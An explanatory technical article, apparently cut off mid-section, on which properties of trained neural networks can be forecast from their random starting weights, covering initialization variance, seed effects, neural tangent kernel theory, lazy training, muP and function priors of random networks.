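# Which behaviors of trained neural networks can be predicted from their initialization

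## What initialization is, and what it would mean to predict from it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does something useful, such as labeling photographs or continuing a text. The network's initialization is the set of weights it has before the first training step, and these are nearly always random. Two training runs that differ only in their initial weights usually end at about the same accuracy, but the trained networks can behave differently on unusual inputs and work differently inside. Predicting from initialization means using the starting weights to forecast what the trained network will be like. Good forecasts would make some training runs unnecessary and help us understand how learning works. How much can be forecast also matters for AI safety, because people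 reason from random networks to trained ones in some safety analyses.

The neurons of a network sit in layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step, and repeats. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, so the order in which examples arrive, called the data order, affects how the weights change.

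Computers generate random numbers from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. Studies differ in what the seed controls, so it is worth checking. In Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), one seed set both the starting weights and the data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the program did not pass the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so runs with three different seeds went through the examples in the same order.

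### How the starting weights are drawn

If every weight started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so they would never differ. Random initial weights avoid this, but their size matters a lot in a deep network because each layer rescales the signal it receives.

The standard example is He initialization, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Take a neuron with n inputs x and independent random weights w that average zero. The variance of its sum y is

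Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²],

where E means the average. If the inputs come from a ReLU layer, they are the previous layer's sums with the negative half set to zero. Those sums are symmetric around zero, so removing the negative half removes half of the average square, and E[x²] is half the previous layer's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w). Setting that factor to 1 keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer, and gives Var(w) = 2/n. A neuron with 200 inputs gets weights with variance 0.01, or a typical size of about 0.1.

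The older "Xavier" rule assumed neurons without the ReLU and used 1/n, which halves the variance at every ReLU layer and shrinks it about a billionfold over 30 layers. In He et al.'s experiments, a 30-layer network learned with 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n. A 22-layer network learned with either rule, and a 14-layer network reached almost identical final error rates (33.8 and 33.9 percent). The original derivation was heuristic, but Nguyen (2021) made it rigorous in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*.

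Starting weights are not always scaled by layer width. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, whose starting values were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations, regardless of the layer's width or depth.

### Two things to predict from

The initialization statistics are the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, including its scale. The rule "variance 2/n" is part of these statistics. The initial draw is the specific set of weights that one run starts with. The distinction is like the one between knowing that a die is fair and knowing that it came up four.

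He and colleagues' 30-layer result is a prediction from statistics, because one can predict that the network with 1/n will stall without seeing any of its individual weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, also studied the statistics of the starting weights. They multiplied the starting weights of image classifiers by a range of scales and averaged the test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, which removes most of the variation between individual draws. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate (small steps), accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. With a well-tuned standard recipe the difference was zero, so even a prediction from statistics must take the training recipe into account.

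Predicting from the particular weights drawn is harder than predicting from the distribution, because the prediction must distinguish between runs that use the same training recipe and draw their weights from the same distribution. Evidence that the scale of the initial weights matters doesn't show that anyone can do this.

### What there is to predict

The coarsest target is whether training works at all, and the variance calculation above predicts this fairly well. Accuracy is a finer target. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a classifier 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points.

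Networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions. In longer training runs of the same kind, two of Jordan's networks with different seeds labeled about 5 percent of the test images differently. The differences can be far larger on inputs unlike the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights or the data order did not change accuracy on familiar inputs, but it often changed accuracy on unfamiliar ones by at least 10 percent, and in the extreme case by more than 90 percent.

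One could also try to predict a single capability. Yang and Park trained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then trained each model further on a new task, judging angles, using only examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all outside them. Although the models' losses after the first stage were within 5 percent of each other, their accuracy on angles that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

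Internal features are another separate target for prediction. The models in that experiment had arranged the cities differently in their internal activity. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal arrangement, their accuracy on the mixed angles rose to about 0.28. Training them to imitate its outputs did not raise their accuracy. Some studies instead predict a relation between two trained networks, such as the loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights.

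### Determined is not the same as predictable

If the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice are fixed, training gives the same result every time, provided the arithmetic is repeatable. It often isn't, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c).

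Engineers can remove this noise. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum in OPEN-1B's training into a fixed order and derived all its randomness from a single seed. They distinguish determinism (the same machine gives the same result every time) from reproducibility (different machines agree to the last bit). OPEN-1B has both, so anyone can replay one of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and check whether the result matches exactly. Larger models can also be trained deterministically. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

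When hardware noise remains, how much it matters depends on what is being predicted. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with identical seeds, so that only hardware noise varied between runs. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, but the image-quality scores had a standard deviation of just 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds also varied.

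OPEN-1B's starting weights, data and training recipe determined its final weights before the first step, but finding those weights still took 48 processors about four weeks. Predicting the outcome requires a rule that gives the answer without running the training.

For some targets, a good shortcut may be hard to find. Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same seeds, but multiplied a single starting weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for pairs with entirely different seeds. So any rule that gives nearly the same forecast for nearly the same starting weights must fail on many of the images where runs disagree. A rule that works could still exist, but it would have to be sensitive to tiny changes in single weights. The same networks' average accuracy is easy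 to forecast, because the number of images a network gets wrong is stable across runs even though the particular images vary.

### How much of the variation belongs to the draw

Suppose m is any number measured on a trained network, such as its accuracy, and the recipe stays fixed while the initial draw and the data order vary independently. The variance of m then splits into two parts:

Var(m) = Var(E[m | initial draw]) + E[Var(m | initial draw)]

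The term before the plus sign measures how much m, averaged over all data orders, varies from draw to draw. The term after it is the variance that remains, on average, once the draw is fixed. The first term divided by the total is the draw's share of the variance. No prediction rule that uses the draw but not the data order can remove a larger fraction of the variance than this.

Take two draws and two data orders, all equally likely.

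| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Draw B | 90 | 92 | 91 |

The two draws average 81 and 91, each 5 away from the overall mean of 86, so the variance between draws is 25. Within each draw, every score is 1 away from the draw's average, which adds a variance of 1. The draw therefore accounts for 25/26 of the total variance, or about 96 percent. The next example rearranges these scores.

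| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 80 | 92 | 86 |
| Draw B | 92 | 80 | 86 |

Both draws average 86, so the draw's share of the variance is zero, and all of the variance (36) lies within draws. The draw still matters, because swapping one draw for the other moves the score by 12 points under either data order. But the score depends on the combination of draw and data order, which statisticians call an interaction, so the draw alone is useless for forecasting.

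In real training, the effect of the starting weights depends heavily on the data order. Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders of ten runs and trained all hundred combinations. A run's original score had almost no correlation with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12), or with how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best original run scored 0.41, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with the other orders. Each combination was trained only once, so the individual scores are noisy. In a separate test that compared the effects of the pretraining seed and the seed of a later training stage, the pretraining seed explained 74 percent of the variance across 43 randomly chosen runs. The pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so the 74 percent can't be attributed to the starting weights.

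Dufour and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result when they paired ten initial draws with fifteen settings of the other random choices. Some draws did better on average, but the draw with the best average came first in only five of the fifteen settings.

A common experiment varies only the draw, measures the spread, and compares it with the spread when everything varies. This comparison can't separate the draw's own effect from its interaction with the data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of small language models had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the draw and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the draw varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. These figures don't show that the draw causes nearly all of the variation, because by the same reasoning the data order would cause nearly all of it too. In the rearranged table, varying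 the draw while holding the order fixed produces the full variance of 36, although the draw's share is zero. Finding that share requires holding the draw fixed and measuring how much of the variation goes away.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment that separates the effect of the initial weights from that of data order. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on four tasks, using every pairing of 25 random draws of the final layer's initial weights with 25 data orders. The other layers started from pretrained weights. On a task of recognizing paraphrases, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 across all runs and 0.058 on average among runs that shared a draw. Squaring these figures to compare variances shows that the draw accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance. An effect this small can still be real,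 and the same draw ranked among the top three on all four tasks.

### What a claim of prediction has to specify

Results on predicting a trained network's behavior from its initialization differ in what they predict and what information they use. Success in predicting accuracy does not carry over to predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs. A prediction may start from the statistics of the initial weights, the specific weights drawn, or those weights together with the order of the training data. It may also rely on information from later in training. For example, a winning ticket is a sparse part of a network that trains well alone from its original starting weights, but the usual way to find one is to train the whole network first.

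Predictions from initialization also differ in the rule they use. In the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, there is a formula. Elsewhere, the rule may be a statistical fit to earlier runs, or there may be no rule because a study shows only that the starting weights made a difference.

Predictions from initialization should be compared with a baseline that ignores the weights. Guessing 94.4 percent accuracy for every one of Jordan's 60,000 classifiers is typically off by about 0.15 points, so a forecast from the initial weights has almost nothing left to improve. When an outcome is rare, the share of correct predictions can be misleading. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models did well on the mixed angles, so a rule that labels every model poor is right 95 percent of the time. The useful test is how many of the 15 a rule can identify.

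## Wide-network theory: what the starting statistics fix

Forecasts from the initialization statistics work best for wide networks. When a neuron adds up thousands of random terms, the distribution of the sum hardly depends on any single term, so theorists can work with averages and ignore the particular weights drawn. They can then forecast well how deep a network can be and still train. Under stricter conditions, they can also derive a formula for the function that the trained network computes.

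### How deep a network can be and still train

The variance calculation behind He initialization works for any weight scale. If the weight variance is s/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, each ReLU layer multiplies the signal's variance by s/2, so L layers multiply it by (s/2)^L. He initialization is the case s = 2. With s = 1.8, each layer multiplies the variance by 0.9, and about 0.5 percent of it is left after 50 layers. With s = 2.2, the variance grows about 117-fold over the same depth. Over five layers, these scales multiply the variance by 0.59 and 1.61, which is why a poor choice of scale does less harm in shallow networks.

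A deep network also has to keep different inputs distinct. If every image produces nearly the same activity in the last layer, training has almost no differences to learn from. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied this by following pairs of inputs through random networks. Their theory treats the sums in each layer as normally distributed, which is accurate for wide layers. It covers bounded activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, but not the ReLU, whose output can grow without limit.

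The central quantity is

χ = s · E[φ′(z)²],

where φ′(z) is the slope of the neuron's function at its input sum z. One layer multiplies the squared difference between two nearly identical inputs by χ. When χ is below 1, differences die out and all inputs end up looking alike. When χ is above 1, small differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. The gradients that training sends backward through the network depend on the same number, because each layer multiplies their average square by χ. They vanish in deep networks with χ below 1 and explode in deep networks with χ above 1.

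For χ below 1, the difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every −1/ln χ layers. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 layers for χ = 0.99. It becomes infinite at χ = 1, which researchers call the edge of chaos.

To test the theory, Schoenholz and colleagues tried to train networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight scales on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Networks could be trained if they were no deeper than about six times the depth scale, which works out to about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. This limit was about the same for both datasets, for short and long training, and for two training algorithms. The theory also predicted the effect of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Switching off even 1 percent of the neurons removes the edge of chaos, and in the experiments it limited trainable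 depth to about 100 layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues found the number six experimentally and had no explanation for it. "Trainable" here means only that the network can fit its training examples. The networks that did so reached 98 percent test accuracy on the digits but only 55 percent on CIFAR-10. So the theory predicts whether a network will learn its training examples, but not how well it will do on new ones.

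Later work extended this approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention layers update each token with information from others. Random starting weights determine how strongly each token initially attends to each of the others. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated how the scale of these weights affects the network. If the weights are small, attention spreads evenly, so every token receives the same average and the tokens become indistinguishable. If they are large, each token attends to a few arbitrary others, which makes training unstable.

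For very long texts, the switch between these two behaviors is sharp. With unrelated tokens of standard size, it happens when the attention scores have a standard deviation of √(2 ln T), where T is the number of tokens. That is about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens, although texts of realistic length need a correction. Small weights are still usable if the network has strong skip connections, which carry each token past the attention layer unchanged. The theory gives the minimum strength for each depth. Giorlandino and Goldt checked this on a 60-layer model trained on short stories, with two starting settings from each of the three predicted regimes. The models that started in either failure regime did not train. The test covered only six settings, but the predictions used only the starting statistics, and the architecture was close to those in use.

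### Predicting the trained function when the weights barely move

A much stronger prediction is possible if training hardly moves the weights. Let θ stand for all the weights, θ0 for their starting values, and f0(x) for the network's output on input x before training. For small movements, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

f(x) ≈ f0(x) + ∇f0(x) · (θ − θ0).

Here ∇f0(x) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Training is in the lazy regime if this approximation stays accurate until the end.

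Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on training inputs x₁, x₂, … with targets y₁, y₂, …. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f0(xᵢ). Putting this into the straight-line formula shows that the output on any input x changes by

−η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f0(x) · ∇f0(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the network's output on input x.

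Now let X stand for all the training inputs, y for their targets, and K(X,X) for the table of kernel values between every pair of them. The errors e = f(X) − y then follow

de/dt = −η K(X,X) e,

where t counts training steps. The eigenvectors of K(X,X) are patterns of error across the training set that keep their shape while training shrinks them. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt).

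With η = 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 falls to 0.7 percent of its starting size after 50 steps, while a pattern with λ = 0.01 is still at 95 percent. The first takes about 46 steps to reach 1 percent, and the second takes about 4,600. We can therefore use the kernel to predict the order in which the network learns patterns before looking at any of the targets.

Once all the training errors have gone, the output on a new input x is

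f(x) = f0(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X)).

The term y − f0(X) is the correction required at each training example. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix gives the weights on the examples that produce all these corrections at once, and multiplying K(x,X) by those weights gives the correction at x.

Suppose there is one training example x₁ with target 3, and that K(x₁,x₁) = 2 and K(x,x₁) = 1. If the untrained network outputs 1 on x₁ and 0.8 on x, training must raise its output on x₁ by 2. The output on x rises by K(x,x₁)/K(x₁,x₁) = 1/2 as much, so it ends at 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

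A linear approximation of the network around its initial weights gives a complete forecast of training. It requires the training data and some measurements on the untrained network, but no training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that the forecast becomes exact as width grows, provided the learning rate stays below a threshold. The gap between the real network and the linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. In one check, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell in proportion to 1/width.

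### What the draw still decides in the lazy regime

In a network of ordinary width, both K and f0 depend on the random draw of starting weights. As the width grows, K approaches a fixed value, because it sums small contributions from every weight and their random variations average out. Jacot and colleagues proved that this value depends only on the network's depth, the function its neurons apply and the variance of its starting weights. They also proved that K stays constant throughout training in the infinite-width limit.

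The initial output f0 never settles in this way. It is a sum of terms with random signs that cancel only in part, so it remains random at any width. Rearranging the formula separates the two influences:

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y + [ f0(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f0(X) ].

The term before the brackets is the same for every draw. The bracketed term is the part of the random initial function that training leaves in place. In the example, the shared term is 1.5 and the bracketed term is 0.3. Another draw might start with outputs of −1 on x₁ and −0.7 on x, and would end at 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 on x, although both networks fit the training example perfectly.

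Two infinitely wide lazy networks can agree on all their training data and still differ on other inputs. With squared loss and small steps, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final function, so the draw of initial weights accounts for all the variance between runs. In Yang and Park's experiments, by contrast, a draw that did well with one data order was no better than average with others.

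Lee and colleagues also derived the distribution of these trained functions over all draws. It generally differs from the distribution obtained by drawing random networks and keeping only those that already fit the data, but the two are the same if training adjusts only the last layer.

The draw's influence can be removed. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) started some of their networks with neurons in matched pairs that had equal input weights and opposite output weights. Each pair cancels, so f0 is zero everywhere and the term in brackets disappears. The initialization statistics and the data then fix everything that an infinitely wide lazy network will compute.

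### What takes a network out of the lazy regime

Lazy training is often described as an effect of width, but Chizat and colleagues showed that it comes from scale. Suppose a network's initial output is zero and one multiplies its output by a large number α. The weights then need to move only 1/α as far to reach the same targets, and over such a short distance the gradients hardly change. For squared loss, they measured this with

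κ = initial error × curvature / slope².

The slope is how fast the output changes with the weights, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both by α, so κ is proportional to 1/α. Training is lazy when κ is far below 1, at any width.

Large starting weights can have the same effect. In a five-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2⁵ = 32. If the initial output stays small, for example because of matched pairs, the larger weights push training toward the lazy regime. This may help explain why Das and colleagues' networks did worse with larger starting weights under plain gradient descent.

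Chizat and colleagues also measured how much lazy training hurts performance. They trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with α = 10 million.

| Network | Test accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, normal |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 91.0% |

Part of this gap comes from slow learning. The lazy networks reached only 61 and 55 percent accuracy on their training data, because many error patterns had tiny eigenvalues. Another group's specially designed lazy network reached 77.4 percent without the usual data augmentation. This is still well below the normally trained networks, so good performance on this task seems to need something that the initial kernel lacks.

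The parameterization, meaning how weights and learning rates scale with width, also matters. Suppose a network has a single hidden layer of n neurons, and its output is their weighted sum divided by √n. At initialization the terms of the sum have random signs, so the sum is about √n in size and the output is about 1. To move the output by 1, training only has to shift each term by 1/√n in the same direction, since n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each term shifts by about 0.01. The shift shrinks to zero as n grows, so an infinitely wide network fits its data while its internal features stay as they were at initialization.

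If we divide the sum by n instead, each neuron must shift by about 1 to move the output by 1, because n × (1/n) × 1 = 1. The features therefore change substantially at any width. The initial output is about √n/n = 1/√n, so the random function f0 shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) sorted a large family of parameterizations of deep networks into those that learn features at infinite width and those that reduce to a fixed kernel. The standard parameterization does not learn features in their analysis. Raising its learning rate doesn't simply fix this, because activity in a standard network with a constant learning rate diverges as width grows, according to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026). Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parameterization (muP), sets each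 layer's starting scale and learning rate so that its features change by a moderate amount at every width.

Results differ on how completely features freeze in the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that features kept changing in wide lazy ReLU networks trained on text, and attributes the difference from Yang and Hu's result to the ReLU and to having at least two hidden layers. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a change in features. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each neuron's change shrinks as the network gets wider, while the combined change of a whole layer still affects the output.

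A high learning rate can also end lazy training. In the straight-line model, one step multiplies an error pattern by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 30, the factor is −2, so the error doubles in size with every step and training diverges. A real network can avoid diverging at such a learning rate because its kernel can change. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) studied a small network trained on a single example. With a high learning rate and strong feature learning, its kernel grew until it reached 2/η and then oscillated around that value, which a forecast based on the initial kernel would not predict.

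### Where practical networks lie

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how quickly an ordinary image classifier moves away from its initial kernel. They trained the network normally, then switched to training its linear approximation at different points. Switching before any normal training gave the lazy prediction from initialization. Switching after three or four passes through the data gave a third or less of that prediction's error. Switching after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes gave about the same error as normal training throughout.

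The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three passes through the data and kept changing slowly afterward. Fort and colleagues also found that the lazy prediction failed even with very small training steps. Ordinary training with tiny steps still beat the straight-line version when both started within the first few passes. A classifier therefore acquires a useful kernel early, but it does so by training on data, so a forecast based on that kernel is not a forecast from initialization.

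In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), the language models' weights and internal activity were both far from their starting values after 5,000 training steps, so their training was not lazy. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a general review of the theory, concludes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. The exact formula for the trained function therefore applies mainly to networks that people rarely use.

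### Why wide networks with changing features can still agree

A network can remain predictable outside the lazy regime. In a very wide muP network, the neurons in a layer behave like independent samples from a single distribution, and training changes that distribution in the same way for every initial draw. The starting statistics therefore determine what proportion of neurons respond to a given pattern, but which neurons respond depends on the draw.

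The network's output averages over its neurons, so their individual differences cancel. The variance between seeds is proportional to 1/width, and the standard deviation to 1/√width. If an output's standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 at width 100, it should be about 0.1 at width 400 and 0.02 at width 10,000. An infinitely wide network that learns features computes the same function whatever the initial draw. In the lazy case, the draw has a lasting effect on the function, but that effect can be calculated, so both kinds of network are predictable.

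Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated how large these differences between seeds should be and how they grow and shrink during training. Their predictions matched measurements on 1,000 small networks of width 256 trained on a single example. Stronger feature learning reduced the final variation on a test input, even though it moves the weights further.

More training data had the opposite effect. In a simplified two-layer network, the variance of the training errors grew in proportion to the number of examples divided by the width. The approximation broke down once the number of examples was similar to the width. Real networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, so this seriously limits the calculation. In deeper networks, variation also built up from layer to layer.

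Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern, though less neatly, when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. At equal training accuracy, wider networks varied less between seeds. But narrow networks also learned more slowly, and below a width of about 100 the simple 1/width correction no longer described the size of the slowdown.

### How far the agreement holds at ordinary widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained muP networks of many widths on three tasks to find the width beyond which widening the network further barely changes its loss curve.

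| Task | Training length | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | one pass | about 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range that people use; the language model GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. Besides agreeing in loss, wide networks gave nearly the same outputs on individual test images and text, and had similar internal features and attention patterns. In the image classifiers, training changed the distribution of neuron activity from its initial bell curve to a different shape, which was nearly the same at every large width. So training clearly changed the features, but the result hardly depended on the random draw of initial weights.

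The agreement weakened with harder tasks and longer training. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind, and this happened later in wider networks. The gap arose mostly because narrowness shifts the typical result, not because of random variation between seeds. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds removes that variation, yet averages of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. A forecast from the infinite-width limit can therefore be wrong even about the average run.

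Networks of different widths behaved less alike when the training data was repeated. When Vyas and colleagues trained on 200,000 images for many passes, the training losses of different widths never became similar, although the test results did. With half the labels deliberately wrong, the differences between seeds were much larger, and averages of narrow networks sometimes did better than averages of wide ones.

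Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed as they increased width, whereas developers usually train larger language models on more data. The experiments therefore leave open what happens when width and training time grow together. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the simplest infinite-width limit describes wide image classifiers well on tasks like CIFAR-10, but predicts better results than real networks achieve when the dataset is large relative to the model. However, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) cites several studies in which the muP limit closely tracked real muP networks over long training runs.

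Networks with nearly identical outputs can still behave differently. Suppose the difference between a classifier's scores for its two leading categories on an image is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16 percent of seeds will then give the other label. Quadrupling the width halves the standard deviation and reduces this to about 2 percent, but runs will still disagree on images where the average difference is smaller. This is one way runs can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on particular images, as Jordan's classifiers did. The test examples that Vyas and colleagues used also resembled the training data, so the agreement may not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

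The infinite-width limit may fix the outcome of training, but computing that outcome can be harder than training the network. The full equations for the variation between seeds require storing a matrix whose number of entries grows as T⁴P⁴, for T training steps and P examples. With 100 steps and 100 examples, that is 10¹⁶ entries. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that the calculation is infeasible for deep networks with large datasets. Vyas and colleagues used their widest trained network in place of the infinite one, which amounts to predicting one training run from another.

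### Using small models to set up large ones

Predicting one run from another is still useful if the other run takes little compute. Under muP, the best learning rate changes little as a model gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), researchers first demonstrated this by tuning a language model with 40 million weights and transferring the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. Developers can transfer the starting scale of the weights in the same way, but the best batch size and training length may not carry over.

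This method's success does not confirm the theory behind it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes the early conjecture that transfer works mainly because features keep changing at infinite width. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that transfer works well even where μP's assumptions fail.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of their large-scale experiments, which included language-model training. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, then kept the pace of feature change similar across widths. They could largely replace muP's scaling with a different schedule for raising the learning rate early in training. The best learning rate for a large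 model can therefore be predicted from a small one, but much of the reason is the training recipe rather than the starting weights.

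## The functions random networks favor, and whether training keeps the preference

Many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, and when we draw weights at random, some functions come up more often than others. The function prior is the probability of drawing each function, and it depends only on the initialization statistics. If training preserved this prior, we could learn what trained networks tend to compute by sampling untrained ones.

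### A function prior worked out by hand

A single neuron is small enough to analyze completely. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Both weights come from the same normal distribution centered on zero. The output for (1, 0) depends on the sign of w₁, the output for (0, 1) on the sign of w₂, and the output for (1, 1) on the sign of their sum, so only six functions can occur.

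| Function | Prior | Share of draws that fit (1, 0) → 1 | Share after training on (1, 0) → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either input is 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy x₁ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 only for (1, 0) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy x₂ | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only for (0, 1) | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

We now add one training example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 1. Throwing away the draws that get this wrong leaves three functions with a total probability of 1/2. Dividing their probabilities by this total gives the posterior, shown in the middle column.

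Training instead corrects the draws that fail. Gradient descent on this example changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero. If w₁ starts out negative, small steps raise it until it is just above zero, and then training stops. If w₂ is also negative, the sum of the weights is still negative and the neuron outputs 0 for (1, 1). Training therefore produces "1 only for (1, 0)" more often than sampling does, and "copy x₁" less often. How much the two distributions differ in real networks has to be measured experimentally.

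### Simple functions get most of the probability

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the function prior of a larger network. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

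In ten billion draws, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function thus gets about 1.1 percent of the draws and the thousandth about 0.001 percent. If all functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. If the formula held for every possible function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can't confirm it for functions much rarer than one in ten billion. Switching between normal and uniform weights, or changing their variance, made very little difference.

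The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's answers as a string of zeros and ones and measured how well a standard compression method could shorten it. Compressed length stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which no algorithm can compute in general. A result from information theory then gives an upper limit on the prior:

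P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of function f, and a and b are constants for the network. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The theory doesn't prove that a network prefers some functions to others. It implies that if there is a strong preference, the favored functions are simple. The sampling supplied the evidence that this network has one.

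Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed this as the main reason networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Patterns in the real world usually have structure, so among the functions that fit the examples, a simple one is likely to be right. They stated openly that the proposal also assumes training picks roughly evenly from all the weight settings that fit the data, which is not true of the single neuron above.

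### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual small-batch version of gradient descent. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, using 10,000 images. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated those 100 answers as the network's function, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They repeated this a million times from new random weights.

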